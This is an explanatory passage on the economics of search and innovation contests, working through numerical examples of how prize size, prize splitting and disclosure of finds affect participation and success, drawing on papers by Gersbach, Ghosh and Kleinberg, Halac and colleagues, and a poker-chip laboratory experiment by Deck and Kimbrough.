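For a target worth $2,000, with *q* equal to one half and a lowest cost of $250, the best prize is about $924. It attracts about 2.8 searchers on average and succeeds 75% of the time, leaving the sponsor an average of about $807 after paying the prize. Rounding the prize up to $1,000 raises the success rate to 80% and lowers the sponsor's average net value by only $10. A sponsor who is unsure how much a find is worth can therefore choose the larger prize at little expense.

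When the crowd is large, the best prize is smaller for an easier target. If *q* rises from one half to one, the best prize falls to $594 and success rises to 87.5%. If *Wq* is no more than *c*, the sponsor should not hold the contest. When the lowest cost is zero, the best prize approaches zero as the crowd grows, because a tiny payment attracts enough people.

With a very large crowd, a public agency that also counts searchers' costs would choose the same prize as a sponsor would. Searchers break even on average, so the sponsor receives the whole net benefit of the contest. The conflict between the sponsor's interest and the public's that arose with two searchers therefore disappears.

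Some sponsors cannot afford the best prize. *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* proposes planting an easy flaw in the software and offering a prize for it as well as for the real one. Suppose a company has a $500 budget and invites two researchers, whose costs are spread evenly up to $1,000. Finding the real flaw is worth $2,000 to the company, the flaw exists with probability one half, and each searcher would find it half the time if it does. Putting the whole budget on the real flaw gives a threshold of $121. The best threshold is $222, but reaching it with a prize for the real flaw alone would take $941. The company can reach it within budget by offering about $160 for a planted flaw that every searcher finds and $340 for the real one. The paper's example uses $214 and $286, but by its own entry condition that split would raise the threshold to $254, which is too high. With the $160 and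 $340 prizes, the chance of finding the real flaw, if there is one, rises from 12% to 21%. The company pays more on average, because somebody is much more likely to claim the prize for the planted flaw.

### Adding a hired expert

A sponsor might hire an expert to search alongside the crowd, pay the expert's costs, and let the expert compete for the prize on equal terms. The expert always searches, so other people expect to win less and some of them stay out.

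Gersbach and colleagues show that this can leave the sponsor worse off. An expert whose chance of finding the target is *qF*(*T*), with *T* taken from the contest with one more invitee, has the same effect as that extra invitee, and so lowers success whenever the extra invitation would. In the example with bunched costs and two people invited, an expert with an 11% chance of finding the target lowers overall success from 31.1% to 29.2%. By a further calculation from their formulas, the expert would need a chance of about 24% to make up for the searchers who stay out.

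The expert in that example is unusual, because any ordinary person who searches is certain to succeed. The expert seems more plausible in the example with evenly spread costs and a $1,999 prize, but does less damage. There, an expert with an 81% chance of finding the target lowers the chance of success from almost 100% to 99.4%. An expert who never fails guarantees success, so the practical risk is hiring a mediocre searcher whom everyone else regards as serious competition.

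Keeping the prize whenever the expert succeeds would discourage the crowd even more. The sponsor would do better to let the expert search first and open the contest only if the expert fails. With the 11% expert, this would raise overall success to about 39%, provided people do not take the expert's failure as a sign that nobody can find the target.

### Contests where people can keep searching

Ozdenoren and Erkurt reach the stricter conclusion that two players are best. They study the contest for the highest value, in which players pay for each draw. With *N* players, a prize *V*, a cost *c* per draw and no limit on draws, each player accepts a result only if it is in the top fraction *Nc*/*V* of possible values. On average, each player therefore makes *V*/(*Nc*) draws and spends *V*/*N*, so total spending on search equals the prize.

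Suppose the prize is $1,000 and each draw costs $10. With two players, each keeps drawing until they get a result in the top 2%, which takes 50 draws and $500 on average. With ten players, each stops at a result in the top 10%, which takes ten draws and $100 on average. Total spending averages $1,000 in both cases, but the best result is slightly better with two players, averaging the 99.3rd percentile rather than the 99.1st. Ozdenoren and Erkurt prove that two players are best however the values are distributed, provided the sponsor sets the optimal prize for each number of players.

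The proof assumes that players can search for as long as they like. If each can make only a few draws, a larger field may be better, particularly when a few results are far better than the rest. Extra players can then also lead everyone to hold out for a better result, at least while draws are cheap. In *On the Role of Group Size in Tournaments*, List, van Soest and colleagues found a similar split in contests where luck affects the result. Effort rises with the number of contestants if good luck is common and falls if it is rare. They report that their theory predicted behavior fairly well in one laboratory experiment and one field experiment.

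A race to find one target differs from all of these contests, so the advice to stop at two players does not carry over. Once someone has found the balloon, further searching cannot produce a better one. Speed also usually matters, whereas players in the Ozdenoren and Erkurt contest lose nothing by taking longer. In the Gersbach model, each person also gets only one attempt. If *q* is one half, two searchers can succeed at most 75% of the time, however large the prize, and a third searcher raises that limit to 87.5%.

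Searchers' total spending can be less than the prize. In the two-person example, searchers spend about half of what they receive, because people with low costs keep a profit. In a very large crowd that profit disappears and spending equals the sponsor's average payout, which is still less than the advertised prize whenever the search can fail. With a $1,000 prize and an 80% chance of success, the crowd spends about $800 on average.

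## Dividing the prize when some searchers are known to be stronger

For a given total, a single prize draws at least as many people as ranked prizes do if every finder is equally likely to come first. In many contests, people know that some finders are more likely to come first than others. A hobbyist who hears that a professional team has entered may still have a fair chance of finding the target, but very little chance of finding it first.

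### A fast searcher and a slow one

In an invented example, two people who know each other's abilities can compete for a $100 prize. The fast searcher finds the target 80% of the time, at a cost of $30. The slow searcher finds it 50% of the time, at a cost of $20. When both find it, the fast one always reports first.

Under winner-takes-all, the slow searcher wins only if it finds the target and the fast one fails, which happens 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% of the time. Its expected prize of $10 is less than its $20 cost, so it stays out. The fast searcher expects $80 and searches alone, so the probability of success is 80%.

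Under a split pot, the slow searcher collects $100 in the same 10% of cases and $50 in the 40% of cases where both succeed. That averages $30, so the slow searcher enters. The fast searcher's average falls to $60, still well above $30. Both now search, and the probability of success rises to 90%.

When finders are equally likely to be first, winner-takes-all and the split pot attract the same people. In this example, both rules would pay out an average of $90 if both people searched, but the split pot moves $20 of that from the fast searcher, who would have searched anyway, to the slow one, who would otherwise stay out. The sponsor could do the same with a single winner by drawing a name at random from everyone who reports the target before a deadline. The slow searcher stays out because winner-takes-all rewards speed, but if the sponsor removes that reward, nobody has a reason to hurry.

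To put this generally, let *q*₁ and *c*₁ be the strong searcher's detection probability and cost, *q*₂ and *c*₂ the weak searcher's, and *V* the prize. Assume that anyone who would just break even takes part. The split pot brings in the weak searcher without losing the strong one if

*q*₂(1 − *q*₁)*V* < *c*₂ ≤ *q*₂(1 − *q*₁/2)*V*

and

*c*₁ ≤ *q*₁(1 − *q*₂/2)*V*

The first condition is that the weak searcher's cost lies between the average winnings under the two rules, which are $10 and $30 in the example. The second is that the strong searcher's cost is at most $60.

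If the second condition fails, sharing the prize can lower the chance of success. For example, say the fast searcher's cost is $65. Under winner-takes-all, the fast searcher still enters, winning $80 on average, and the contest succeeds 80% of the time. Under the split pot, the slow searcher expects at least $30 whatever the fast one does, and so enters. The fast searcher would then average only $60 and stays out, so the chance of success drops to 50%. Both contests draw one searcher, so a sponsor who looked only at participation would see no difference.

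Ranked prizes can also draw more searchers than a single prize when people know who is faster. With two prizes of $50, the fast searcher expects $40 and the slow one $25, so both enter.

| Prizes | Fast searcher expects if both search | Slow searcher expects if both search | Who searches | Success probability | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of $100 | $80 | $10 | Fast only | 80% | $80 |
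| Split pot of $100 | $60 | $30 | Both | 90% | $90 |
| Two of $50 | $40 | $25 | Both | 90% | $65 |
| One of $200 | $160 | $20 | Both | 90% | $180 |

A single prize would have to reach $200 before the slow searcher took part, and most of that money would go to the fast one. The two $50 prizes attract the same searchers for about a third of the cost.

A sponsor who can choose the total should compare two prizes with a single prize large enough to attract only the fast searcher. A single prize of $37.50 does this, and costs $30 on average for an 80% chance of success. Two prizes of $40 attract both searchers and cost $52 on average for a 90% chance. The extra ten percentage points cost $22, so the second prize is worth offering if a find is worth more than $220 to the sponsor.

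These results depend on the target being fairly easy to find. With two equal prizes, the slow searcher expects *q*₂*V*/2, which is more than the *q*₂(1 − *q*₁)*V* expected from a single prize only if the fast searcher succeeds more than half the time. If the detection probabilities were 8% and 5% instead of 80% and 50%, the slow searcher would average $4.60 from a single $100 prize, $4.80 from a split pot and $2.50 from two $50 prizes. The fast searcher would usually fail, so being slower would hardly matter, and money set aside for a second finder would mostly go unclaimed. For a hard target, ranked prizes remain a bad idea even when everyone knows who is stronger, and the split pot has only a slight advantage over a single prize.

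### Paying more for second place

Sarne and Lepioshkin study the same problem in contests for the best entry. They prove that a single prize is best whenever contestants are alike, and conclude that any gain from several prizes must come from differences between contestants. Their contestants know one another's costs and general ability, but not how good any particular entry will be.

In one example, a strong contestant's entry is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 2, and a weak contestant's anything from 0 to 1. Entering costs the strong contestant 0.1 and the weak one 0.23, and the sponsor has 0.4 for prizes. If both enter, the strong contestant wins three times out of four, so a single prize is worth only 0.1 on average to the weak one, who stays out. Moving money to second place helps because the weak contestant usually finishes there, but the second prize must be about two-thirds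 of the budget, nearly twice the first prize, to cover the weak contestant's cost.

The sponsor in this example is better off if the weak contestant stays out. By the paper's formulas, a single prize of 0.4 leaves the sponsor 0.6 on average. As money moves to second place, the strong contestant still enters alone, but for a smaller first prize, and the sponsor keeps the unclaimed second prize. The sponsor's net value rises to about 0.86 just before the weak contestant starts to enter, then falls to about 0.68. A single prize of 0.1 would be better still, because it is just enough to attract the strong contestant and leaves the sponsor 0.9. As with interchangeable searchers, the second prize is an indirect way of cutting the first.

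Another of their examples supports a second prize more strongly. The strong contestant's entry is worth up to 3.3 and costs 0.165, while the weak one's is worth up to 2.3 and costs 0.22. Prizes of about 0.102 for first place and 0.283 for second, 0.385 in total, exactly cover each contestant's entry cost on average. No contest can attract both for less. A single prize would have to be about 0.63 to attract the weak contestant.

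However, the sponsor gains only a little, netting about 1.53 with both contestants and about 1.49 with the cheapest single prize, which attracts only the strong one. The arrangement is also fragile. Sarne and Lepioshkin describe it as having only one equilibrium, in which both contestants enter, but by their own rules there is another in which neither does. This is because anyone who entered alone would come first and win 0.102, which covers neither contestant's cost.

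Another reason to avoid making the second prize larger than the first in a search contest is that a person who finds a balloon can keep quiet until somebody else reports it, and then claim the larger prize. Finishing second on purpose is harder in a contest for the best entry.

Sarne and Lepioshkin also consider one strong contestant with a cost of 0.32 and four weak ones with costs of 0.2 each, competing for prizes that total 1. Leaving aside equilibria in which contestants randomize, a single prize attracts the strong contestant and one weak one. A second weak contestant joins when second place gets 13% of the money, and a third joins when it gets 45%, bringing the total to four. Somewhere between 57% and 61%, the strong contestant drops out and the fourth weak one enters, so the total stays at four. Above 80%, there is an equilibrium in which nobody enters.

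These prizes would work less well in a search, because a second entrant collects the second prize only by also finding the target.

### People who know how good they are

In Ghosh and Kleinberg's model, people know how good their own entry is, such as a photograph they have already taken, but not how good the others' entries are. When everyone has the same cost, people enter if their entry's quality is above some cutoff.

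The sponsor needs to attract the person right at the cutoff, who will be the weakest entrant. A single prize is worth very little to this person, who wins it only if nobody else enters. With several equal prizes, that person wins one if there are fewer rivals than prizes.

To prove that equal prizes attract the most entrants, Ghosh and Kleinberg break unequal prizes into sets of equal ones. For example, prizes of $600, $300 and $100 amount to three contests run together, with one prize of $300, two prizes of $200 and three prizes of $100. One of the three contests must give the person at the cutoff at least as much per dollar of prize money as the other two. The sponsor can therefore put the whole $1,000 into that kind of contest without losing any entrants.

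The best number of prizes depends on how large the total prize money is relative to the cost of entering. Suppose the total is $1,000, each entry costs $100 and the crowd is very large. By the paper's formula, a single prize attracts 2.3 people on average and leaves a 10% chance that nobody enters. Eight prizes of $125 are best, attracting 5.6 people on average and reducing the chance of an empty contest to 0.4%. The sponsor also pays about $670 on average instead of $900, because a single prize overpays people who know they are likely to win.

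A single prize is best only when the entry cost is high relative to the total prize. With *n* people, the total prize can be at most (1 + 1/(*n* − 1))^(*n* − 1) times the entry cost. This limit is 2 for two people and approaches about 2.72 as *n* grows, so in a large crowd the entry cost must be at least about 37% of the total prize.

Ghosh and Kleinberg's model concerns the quality of entries, but it also describes a search in which everyone who looks is certain to find the target and people know how fast they are. Speed then takes the place of quality. The formula also extends to an uncertain search, although this extension is not in the paper. Suppose everyone in a very large crowd has the same cost *c* and the same detection probability *q*, and people differ only in speed. The slowest searcher wins a single prize only if everyone else fails, so people join until *qV* times the chance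 that everyone else fails has fallen to *c*. This makes the success probability 1 − *c*/(*qV*). The table gives the results of this extension.

| Lone searcher's expected winnings, as a multiple of cost | Success with one prize | Success with the best number of equal ranked prizes | Success with a split pot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% (one prize) | 80% |
| 3 | 67% | 70% (two prizes) | 94% |
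| 4 | 75% | 82% (three prizes) | 98% |
| 10 | 90% | 99.6% (eight prizes) | Over 99.9% |

The split pot draws as many searchers as it would if nobody knew who was fast, because speed does not affect anyone's winnings. It also draws at least as many as any ranked prizes in which a lower rank never pays more than a higher one. Under those prizes, the slowest searcher expects to win no more than the average searcher does, while a split pot pays everyone the average and leaves no money unclaimed. Ghosh and Kleinberg do not consider the split pot, because they require the sponsor to fix the sum for each rank before knowing how many people will enter.

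The drawback of a split pot is that anyone might stay out, whereas under ranked prizes the slow searchers are the first to stay out. A sponsor looking for a missing hiker could reasonably prefer fewer but faster searchers.

### When costs differ as well as ability

The best entrants often have the highest costs, because their time is valuable. Ghosh and Kleinberg could not identify the ideal prizes for this case, but they proved that the average quality of the best entry under winner-takes-all is at least one-third of what those prizes would achieve, whatever the relation between cost and quality.

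The one-third comes from splitting people into two groups by cost. Suppose the prize money totals $1,000, and put people with costs above $500 in one group and everyone else in the other. Two or more equal prizes pay at most $500 each, so nobody in the higher-cost group would enter for them. Winner-takes-all therefore gets at least as good a top entry as the ideal contest gets from that group. In the lower-cost group, anyone with at least an even chance of winning expects at least $500, which covers their cost. Ghosh and Kleinberg show that this is enough to secure at least half the quality that the ideal contest gets from that group. The ideal contest can therefore produce at most three times as much as winner-takes-all, counting one times from the higher-cost group and two times from the lower-cost group.

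The guarantee is weak, since a sponsor could lose two-thirds of the attainable quality, but it holds even if the sponsor doesn't know who might enter. It applies to the quality of the best entry, not to the number of entrants.

Ghosh and Kleinberg show that those two aims can require very different prizes. In a version of their example with $1,000 in prize money, half of a very large crowd are experts who produce work of quality 20 at a cost of about $900. The other half produce work of quality 1 at a cost of about $1. Offering 500 prizes of $2 attracts an average of at least 250 low-cost people and no experts. To attract an expert, the first prize has to be at least $899, and the roughly $100 left over can cover the costs of only about a hundred others. A sponsor should therefore divide the money differently depending on whether they want a lively community or one expert.

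In *Markets for ideas*, Pavel Kireyev, a marketing professor at the business school INSEAD, looked for such effects in real contests for advertising ideas. The data covered 181 contests with 8,875 participants, held between 2011 and 2015 on a platform whose clients included Google and General Electric. The data also identified people who viewed a contest page but did not enter, which gives some information about those the prizes failed to attract.

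Kireyev fitted a model to these data and used it to simulate other prizes. INSEAD Knowledge's *The Secret to Successful Crowdsourcing Contests?* reports that most sponsors would have received more and better entries by giving prizes to 20% to 30% of the expected entries, with no more than one per person. The additional prizes drew in less skilled people who would otherwise have stayed out. Offering three or four prizes instead of two made little difference. These results depend on the model's accuracy, although Cason and colleagues also found in the laboratory that sharing a prize brought in weaker entrants. A sponsor who needs only one find would gain less, because most of the additional prizes would pay for finds of the same target.

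Offering several prizes can also protect against a poor turnout. Stouras, Hutchison-Krupat and Chao (2022), in *The Role of Participation in Innovation Contests*, consider a firm that knows how many people could enter but not how able each of them is. If the firm sets its standard too high, it may get too few entries to be useful. If it sets the standard too low, so many people enter that they stop trying hard. They argue that firms offer multiple awards to avoid getting too few entries. Their firm also wants the best submission, and it can use a second entry if the first is poor. A search sponsor also fears that nobody useful will enter, but a second prize is a good remedy only if it attracts people whom a larger first prize would not.

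### Sponsors who compete for the same people

The cases so far have involved only one contest. Stouras, Erat and Lichtendahl (2025) consider two firms that run contests at the same time, where each person is free to choose between them and luck affects who wins. They find that the competing firms offer fewer and larger prizes than a firm without a rival would.

When searchers are alike, the theorem on ranked prizes also suggests that a sponsor who reserves part of the money for later finders would lose searchers to a rival who offers the same total without reserving any. A split pot would not have this problem.

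When people know who is fast, the prize rule affects which searchers a sponsor attracts. In the example with a $100 prize, the fast searcher competing against the slow one expects $80 under winner-takes-all and $60 from a split pot. The slow searcher expects $10 under winner-takes-all and $30 from a split pot. If both contests were available with the same opponent, the fast searcher would choose the single prize and the slow one the split pot. A sponsor who splits the prize to increase participation may therefore attract mainly the slower searchers if a rival offers a single prize.

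### When one searcher has pulled ahead

A searcher who starts level may fall behind later, and a long search gives people time to notice. *Hail Mary Pass* (Liu 2023) models a race between two people who can see each other's progress. Both pay a running cost while they continue. At any moment the leader is more likely to succeed than the follower, and the race ends when either succeeds. This is closer to a search contest than a contest for the best entry is, because the sponsor of a search needs one success and wants it soon.

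Under a single prize, the follower quits once the gap is large enough. Before that, the follower takes any gamble that might close the gap, even one that loses ground on average, because steady work would only preserve the leader's advantage. When the follower is close to quitting, the leader may also gamble to try to force the follower out, but only if the gamble gains ground on average.

A sponsor who wants a quick result would like the follower to stay. Liu proves that keeping the follower in for as long as possible also minimizes the expected time to success. The best way to do this depends on the budget. Let *a* be the leader's rate of success, *b* the follower's, *c* each person's running cost and *B* the budget. A single prize is best if

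(*a* + *b*)*B*/2 < *c*

If the left side is larger than *c*, the sponsor should divide the money almost equally, with slightly more for the winner.

Suppose the leader succeeds at a rate of 0.15 per week and the follower at 0.05, and searching costs each of them $100 a week. Together they take five weeks on average, while the leader alone would take nearly seven. If the whole $1,200 budget goes to the winner, searching is worth $60 a week to the follower, which is less than it costs, so the follower continues only in the hope of taking the lead. If they each receive about $600 when either succeeds, searching is worth about $120 a week to each of them, and neither has any reason to quit.

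If an $800 prize were divided equally, it would be worth only $80 a week to each searcher, which is not enough to keep anyone searching indefinitely. The sponsor does better to offer the winner the whole $800, because a larger gap between winning and losing gives the follower more reason to catch up. Equal division becomes the better choice at $1,000. Above $2,000 the division no longer matters, because even a winner-takes-all prize covers the follower's weekly cost.

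Winner-takes-all is therefore best in Liu's race only when the budget is small. But the second payment in this model goes to someone who was still searching, and had found nothing, when the other person succeeded. Ranked prizes and shares of a split pot go only to finders. A sponsor who copied this arrangement would have to check that the loser had really been searching, because otherwise anyone could sign up, do no searching and collect $600.

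## Choosing what to announce when the target may not be findable

A long search also gives people time to doubt that anyone can find the target. The software flaw that worries a company may not exist, and the 10% improvement that Netflix wanted might have been impossible. Each failed attempt makes it more likely that the target can't be found, so people get discouraged sooner when they hear about others' failures as well as their own.

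A single prize still outperforms ranked prizes if searchers' doubt that the target can be found stays fixed throughout the contest. If that doubt grows, the sponsor can slow its growth by choosing what to announce. In a public contest, the sponsor announces each find at once, so searchers who hear nothing know that everyone else has failed so far too. If the sponsor announces nothing until the deadline, as in a hidden contest, searchers can still hope that someone has succeeded.

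Halac and colleagues study which combination of prize rule and announcements gives the best chance of a find. They show that changing both the prize rule and the announcements of a public winner-takes-all contest can improve that chance, but changing only one of them never does. Marina Halac told Columbia Business School that most people assume the public winner-takes-all contest is best.

### Two people with two attempts each

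The paper's simplest example has two risk-neutral people, who can each search in two periods at a cost of *c* per attempt. If the target is findable, each attempt succeeds with probability *q*, independently of the others; otherwise every attempt fails. Neither person can see whether the other is searching. The sponsor gains nothing from a second find, so it wants both people to keep trying until one of them succeeds. The contest rules therefore matter most to someone who failed in the first period and is deciding whether to try again.

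Suppose the prize *V* is $1,000, an attempt costs $100, *q* is one half, and the chance *p*₀ that the target is findable is also one half. The paper uses the same proportions with a prize of 1.

Under public winner-takes-all, the contest is over if anyone finds the target in the first period. If nobody does, both people know about two failures. The chance that the target is findable is then

*p*₂ = *p*₀(1 − *q*)² / [*p*₀(1 − *q*)² + 1 − *p*₀]

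In the example it falls from 50% to 20%. Somebody who finds the target in the second period gets $1,000 if the other person fails and $500 on average if the other person also succeeds, which averages *V*(1 − *q*/2), or $750. Both people try again if

*p*₂*qV*(1 − *q*/2) ≥ *c*

The left side is 0.2 × 0.5 × $750 = $75. That is less than the $100 cost, so both give up.

A public split pot leads to the same condition after two failures, because a find in the second period pays the same on average. The two rules differ when one person has already succeeded. The other person then knows that the target is findable and can claim half the prize by finding it too, so searching is worthwhile if *qV*/2 ≥ *c*. In the example, this search earns $250 on average. A second find doesn't help the sponsor, and the chance of one reduces the average reward for an early find from $750 to $625.

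Copying also gives people a reason to wait until someone else shows that the target is findable. By a further calculation, a person whose rival searches at once would net $75 on average by also searching at once, but $87.50 by secretly sitting out the first period. A public split pot can therefore also discourage some of the first attempts.

In a hidden winner-takes-all contest, somebody who has failed once does not know whether the prize is still available. Let *r* be the chance that the other person has already found the target, given your own failure. Your failure lowers the chance that the target is findable from one half to one third, and the other person would have found it half the time, so *r* is one sixth. The condition for a second attempt is

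(1 − *r*)*p*₂*qV*(1 − *q*/2) ≥ *c*

The left side is now $62.50, even lower than in the public contest. If an attempt cost $70 instead of $100, both people would try again in the public contest but not in the hidden one.

Under a hidden split pot, a second attempt still has value if the other person has succeeded. In that case the target is certainly findable and half the prize is available, so the attempt is worth $250. If the other person has failed, it is worth $75, as before. The condition is

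*rqV*/2 + (1 − *r*)*p*₂*qV*(1 − *q*/2) ≥ *c*

One sixth of $250 plus five sixths of $75 is about $104, so both people try again.

| Average value of a second attempt | Public | Hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Winner-takes-all | $75 after two failures, nothing after a rival's find | $62.50 |
| Split pot | $75 after two failures, $250 after a rival's find | $104 |

The probability of success is 37.5% when both people stop after one attempt and about 47% when both make a second.

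### Why the sponsor has to change both features

The $104 is a weighted average of the two values in the public split pot, $75 when both people have failed and $250 when one has succeeded. The $75 is too little to persuade people to continue and the $250 is more than enough, but the sponsor needs them to continue only when both have failed. In a hidden contest, people can't tell the two situations apart, so the strong incentive in one makes up for the weak incentive in the other.

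Under winner-takes-all, the chance that a rival has already succeeded gives a searcher no strong incentive to keep trying, because a second success wins nothing. When results are hidden, a searcher can still win only if the rival has failed, so they have to assume that failure when working out what a win is worth. Hiding the result therefore leaves the discouragement from a rival's failure in place and adds the fear of having already lost.

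A hidden split pot can keep searchers from giving up before a second attempt only if *qV*/2 is greater than *c*. This means that someone who knew a rival had already found the target would still think it worth searching for half the prize. If not, the sponsor should keep the contest public and give the whole prize to the first finder.

In the example, the second attempts cost the two people a combined $150 on average and raise the probability of success by about nine percentage points. A public agency that counts searchers' costs would therefore prefer the hidden split pot only if a find were worth more than $1,600. Halac and colleagues show that public winner-takes-all is ideal for such an agency when the prize equals the value of a find. A hidden split pot becomes attractive when that value is well above what the agency can afford to offer.

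The searchers themselves do worse under the hidden split pot. Each nets about $59 on average, compared with $87.50 under public winner-takes-all, because the rival keeps searching for longer. If joining the contest cost $70 before the first attempt, perhaps for travel or equipment, people would join the public winner-takes-all contest but not the hidden split pot. A rule that keeps searchers going for longer can therefore reduce participation. The paper does not make this calculation, because it assumes a fixed number of people who all face the same cost.

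### Longer contests with more people

In the paper's main model, any number of people can search continuously until a deadline. Searching costs each person *c* per unit of time, and if the target is findable, each finds it at rate *λ*. Under public winner-takes-all, everyone continues until somebody succeeds or the chance that the target is findable falls to *c*/(*λV*). The probability of success doesn't depend on how many people take part, because a larger group does the same total amount of searching in less time.

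Suppose two people compete for $1,000, and searching costs each of them $100 a week. The target is findable with probability one half, and if it is, each person finds it at a rate of 0.4 per week. By the paper's formulas, under public winner-takes-all both give up after about 1.4 weeks without success, when the probability that the target is findable has fallen to 25%. The contest succeeds 33% of the time. Under a hidden split pot, each continues for up to 1.7 weeks and the success rate rises to 37.5%. A public winner-takes-all contest would need a prize of $1,250 to match that rate.

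With more people, the best contest may lie between public and hidden. The sponsor divides the prize equally among all finders and makes a single announcement, once a set number of people have succeeded. That number, *n*\*, is the largest *n* for which

*λV*/*n* ≥ *c*

In the $1,000 example, *n*\* is four, because four finders would each get $250, and searching for a $250 share is worth $100 a week. If ten people took part, the sponsor would stay silent until the fourth find.

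If the sponsor promises to announce the fourth find, searchers who have heard nothing know that at most three others have succeeded. They can hope that some have, because that would prove the target is findable and still leave a share worth pursuing. Without the promise, a searcher who thought that four or more had succeeded would want to stop, because a fifth of the prize is too little.

Halac and colleagues prove that this is the best contest among those that never pay a later finder more than an earlier one, treat everybody alike and do not choose announcements at random. If *λV*/2 is less than *c*, the sponsor should announce the first find. Everyone then stops, as in public winner-takes-all. If *λV*/*N* is greater than *c*, where *N* is the number of people, searching is worthwhile even if everybody splits the prize, so the sponsor should announce nothing before the deadline.

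A hidden split pot therefore has the advantage over public winner-takes-all when searching costs little relative to the prize and the group is small. It is also more likely to have the advantage when the target initially seems less likely to be findable. If everyone knew that the target was findable, other people's failures would not discourage anyone, so hiding them would not help and no contest could beat public winner-takes-all. Similarly, in the simpler model with one attempt each, the split pot could only equal a single prize. Public winner-takes-all is also unbeatable if people's methods differ so much that one person's failure is no evidence about another's chances.

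Under a hidden split pot, the best group size can be greater than one. In the paper's example, the target is findable with probability 95%, and a group of three does best. By the paper's formulas, their success probability is 94.8%, compared with 93.2% under public winner-takes-all. Because success cannot exceed 95%, this gain cuts the chance that the target is findable but missed from 1.8% to 0.2%. The hidden split pot still does better than public winner-takes-all with as many as 13 people.

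A sponsor who can also choose the prize should offer a large one, split among those who succeed and with finds kept hidden, if a find is valuable enough. If a find is worth little, the sponsor should offer a small prize in a public winner-takes-all contest. These results require the sponsor to pay out the full prize whenever somebody succeeds. Halac and colleagues contrast them with work by the economist Sofia Moroni, who found that full disclosure is best when the sponsor has no budget limit and can adjust its payments more freely.

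### Keeping a find secret

A hidden contest works only if the finders keep quiet too. Somebody who has found the target wants the others to stop, because each additional finder reduces everyone's share. But announcing the find also proves that the target is findable. When *λV*/*N* is at least *c*, the news always makes the others search more, so a finder has no reason to share it. When *λV*/*N* is less than *c*, a finder might announce a success to discourage rivals, but it may be difficult to convince them without revealing the find. A Netflix contestant, for example, probably could not have proved that an algorithm worked without showing it to competitors.

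The sponsor may also be unable to keep a find secret. If a missing hiker were rescued or a fugitive arrested, everyone would know the search was over. Secrecy may be easier with a software flaw, since a company has its own reasons not to publish one before repairing it. Halac and colleagues point out that a sponsor in a hurry also benefits from a public winner-takes-all contest because it can use the find immediately, while a hidden contest that splits the prize has to run until its deadline.

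Until 2013, US patent law had some features of a hidden split pot. It gave the patent to the first person to invent, even if somebody else filed first, so inventors had less reason to file quickly and reveal their success. Rival claimants often settled by licensing the invention to each other, which in effect shared the prize. The current rule favors the first person to file, so it resembles a public winner-takes-all contest. Halac and colleagues suggest that the old rule may have encouraged some inventors to persist because it kept them from learning how few others had succeeded.

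### Testing the four contests with poker chips

In *Experimenting with Contests for Experimentation*, Deck and Kimbrough (2017) tested the two-person example in the laboratory. The prize was $40, an attempt cost $6, and there was an 80% chance that the target was findable. They varied only the detection probability. The table shows the four conditions applied to their numbers, assuming that a rival who has failed will also try again.

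| Detection probability | Public winner-takes-all, after two failures | Hidden winner-takes-all | Hidden split pot | Copying a known find in a public split pot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | $1.53 | $1.47 | $1.51 | $1.00 |
| 0.25 | $6.06 | $4.92 | $5.86 | $5.00 |
| 0.50 | $7.50 | $5.00 | $8.33 | $10.00 |
| 0.75 | $3.75 | $2.34 | $7.97 | $15.00 |
| 1.00 | $0 | $0 | $0 | Cannot arise |

When an attempt has a 0.75 chance of finding a findable target, a failure is strong evidence that the target is not findable. Two failures lower the chance that it is findable from 80% to 20%. In a public winner-takes-all contest, a second attempt is then worth only $3.75, less than its $6 cost. In a hidden contest, a searcher knows only about their own failure, which leaves the chance at 50%. If the hidden contest also splits the pot, a second attempt is worth $7.97, which is more than it costs.

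At 0.25 the ranking reverses, with a second attempt worth $6.06 under public winner-takes-all and $5.86 under the hidden split pot. Two failures still leave a 69% chance that the target is findable, so people in the public contest have little reason to give up. Half the prize is also too small to justify copying a known find, so the hidden split pot has no strong incentive to mix in.

This reversal is a weaker prediction than the one at 0.75, because the two values differ by only 20 cents. It also depends on what each person expects the other to do. If your rival were going to give up, your second attempt in the hidden split pot would be worth $6.56, so one of the two people should continue. The contest would then succeed about 46% of the time, compared with 55% under public winner-takes-all, where both continue. At 0.75, the hidden split pot raises the probability of success only from 75%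 to just under 80%, even if it leads everyone to make a second attempt, because one round of searching finds most targets that are easy to find.

The 56 participants, mostly undergraduates at the University of Alaska Anchorage, searched by drawing poker chips from a bag of 20. Drawing a green chip meant finding the target. A roll of a ten-sided die determined whether the target was findable. On a 1 or a 2, all the chips were black. On any other number, the bag contained some green chips, and participants knew how many there would be. Each draw cost a participant $6 that they would otherwise have kept.

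Everyone began with five choices about drawing alone. They then filled in forms for the hidden split pot, hidden winner-takes-all, public winner-takes-all and public split pot, in that order. On each form, participants assumed they had drawn a black chip the first time and chose whether to draw again. At the end, they could cross out any contest they did not want to enter and keep $12 instead. They could also go back and change earlier answers. Deck and Kimbrough paid each person for one of the 25 tasks, selected by a die roll at the end.

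The theory predicts the same first-period choices in all four contests, and the results mostly agreed. Averaged over the contests, 85% of participants entered at a detection probability of 0.25, and 93% did so at both 0.50 and 0.75. Differences between the contests were statistically significant only at 0.05, where more people entered the public contests. However, entry was only slightly higher at 1.00 (71%), where a first attempt was worth $16, than at 0.05 (66%), where it was worth less than $2. Participants had to cross out a contest to avoid it, which may have led some to stay in contests that were not worth entering.

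Second attempts differed much more. At 0.75, the proportion of participants who would try again was 60 percentage points higher in the hidden split pot than in the public winner-takes-all contest after two failures. The difference was not significant at the other four values, including 0.25, where the theory favors public winner-takes-all but the hidden split pot was four points ahead.

Participants also copied known finds when copying was optimal in theory. In the public split pot at 0.75, they were 59 percentage points more likely to try again after a rival's success than after two failures. At 0.50, the increase was 16 percentage points. At the two lowest values, where copying was worth less than it cost, there was no significant increase.

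Contrary to the theory, hiding the results at 0.75 increased second attempts even when a single winner took the whole prize. Deck and Kimbrough estimate that the rate of second attempts was about 43 points higher in the hidden winner-takes-all contest than in the public one. Splitting the pot added only another 16, so most of the hidden split pot's advantage came from hiding the results. Many participants seem to have given too little weight to the chance that a rival had already won. A sponsor might benefit from this mistake, but people who enter many contests could learn to avoid it.

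The experiment is better evidence about persistence than about first entry. Participants filled in all the forms on second attempts as if the first attempt had already happened, and they decided whether to enter only after thinking through every later choice. Each pair also had only one prize and two periods. The results therefore give a sponsor some reason to hide failures from people who are already searching, but little reason to expect that hiding them will attract more searchers.

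### How people react to news of a rival

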